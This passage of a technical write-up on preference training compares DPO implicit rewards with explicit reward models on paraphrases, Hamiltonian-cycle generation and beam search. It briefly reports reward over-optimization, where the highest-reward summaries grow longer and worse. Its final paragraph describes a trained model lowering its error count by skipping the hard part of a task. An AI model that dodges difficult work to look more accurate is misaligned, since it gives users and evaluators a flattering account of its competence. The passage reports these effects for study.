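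### The same mistake in other words

A model that has learned to multiply should prefer "36" to "38" and also "thirty-six dollars" to "thirty-eight dollars". There is little reason to expect the second preference from training on the edited token alone with plain DPO. In the earlier calculation with separate logits, raising "36" and lowering "38" also made "thirty" about a fifth less likely.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested rewording on a larger scale in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained two versions of each of six language models on UltraFeedback. One version used the DPO loss and ranked answers by their implicit rewards. The other used an explicit reward, a single score that a small added layer computes from the network's hidden state at the end of the answer. They then tested both versions on new answers, on paraphrases and translations of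 those answers, and on mathematics and code.

The explicit reward models often ranked new UltraFeedback answers more accurately, and they also did better on the paraphrases and translations. The implicit models did about as well or better on mathematics and code, so they were not weaker on every unfamiliar test.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how training changes the two rewards. Two answers with the same meaning can produce similar hidden states, so raising the explicit reward of one tends to raise that of the other. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one answer may not change a paraphrase's reward, or may even lower it. Razin and colleagues also construct simple cases in which an implicit reward model provably fails on tokens it never saw in training, while an explicit one succeeds if its hidden states are well organized.

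This is evidence that models rely on wording after ordinary preference training. The researchers reworded whole answers from UltraFeedback, so the result does not show how a model trained on one-span edits would treat a reworded version of the same mistake. The Crome team ran a related test on reWordBench, which rewrites answers without changing their meaning, and reported better robustness than the baselines. They trained their model with both edits and ties, so the improvement cannot be credited to the edits alone.

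### Letting the model write

Even perfect rankings would not show that a model can produce the better answer. Razin and colleagues demonstrate this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding a valid one can be very hard. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes in which only the chosen one was a valid cycle. Its implicit rewards ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the 98.0% for an explicit reward model. But the model produced no valid cycles when asked to write routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

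They also prove that this can happen in general. Implicit rewards can place every correct answer above every incorrect one by $\delta$, while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the limit is about 2.7. A model that initially solves a problem once in a million attempts could then rank all answers correctly and still solve it fewer than three times in a million.

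Searching for text to which the trained model assigns high probability helps only up to a point. Rafailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step, and show that for an optimal DPO model this is equivalent to searching for high reward. Using five beams improved win rates against the preferred human summaries by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell, so the text with the highest learned reward was not the best.

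Some of the better evidence for localization comes from free generation. Models hallucinated less after training on human corrections, made fewer substitution errors and omissions after RISE, and wrote shorter messages in Hua and colleagues' guessing game.

A model can also make fewer errors by avoiding the difficult part of a task, as the drop in coverage in Xiao and colleagues' experiments suggests. A model trained on the apple pair might likewise skip the product and write only the total. A test of its multiplication should therefore count the products it attempts as well as those it gets wrong.
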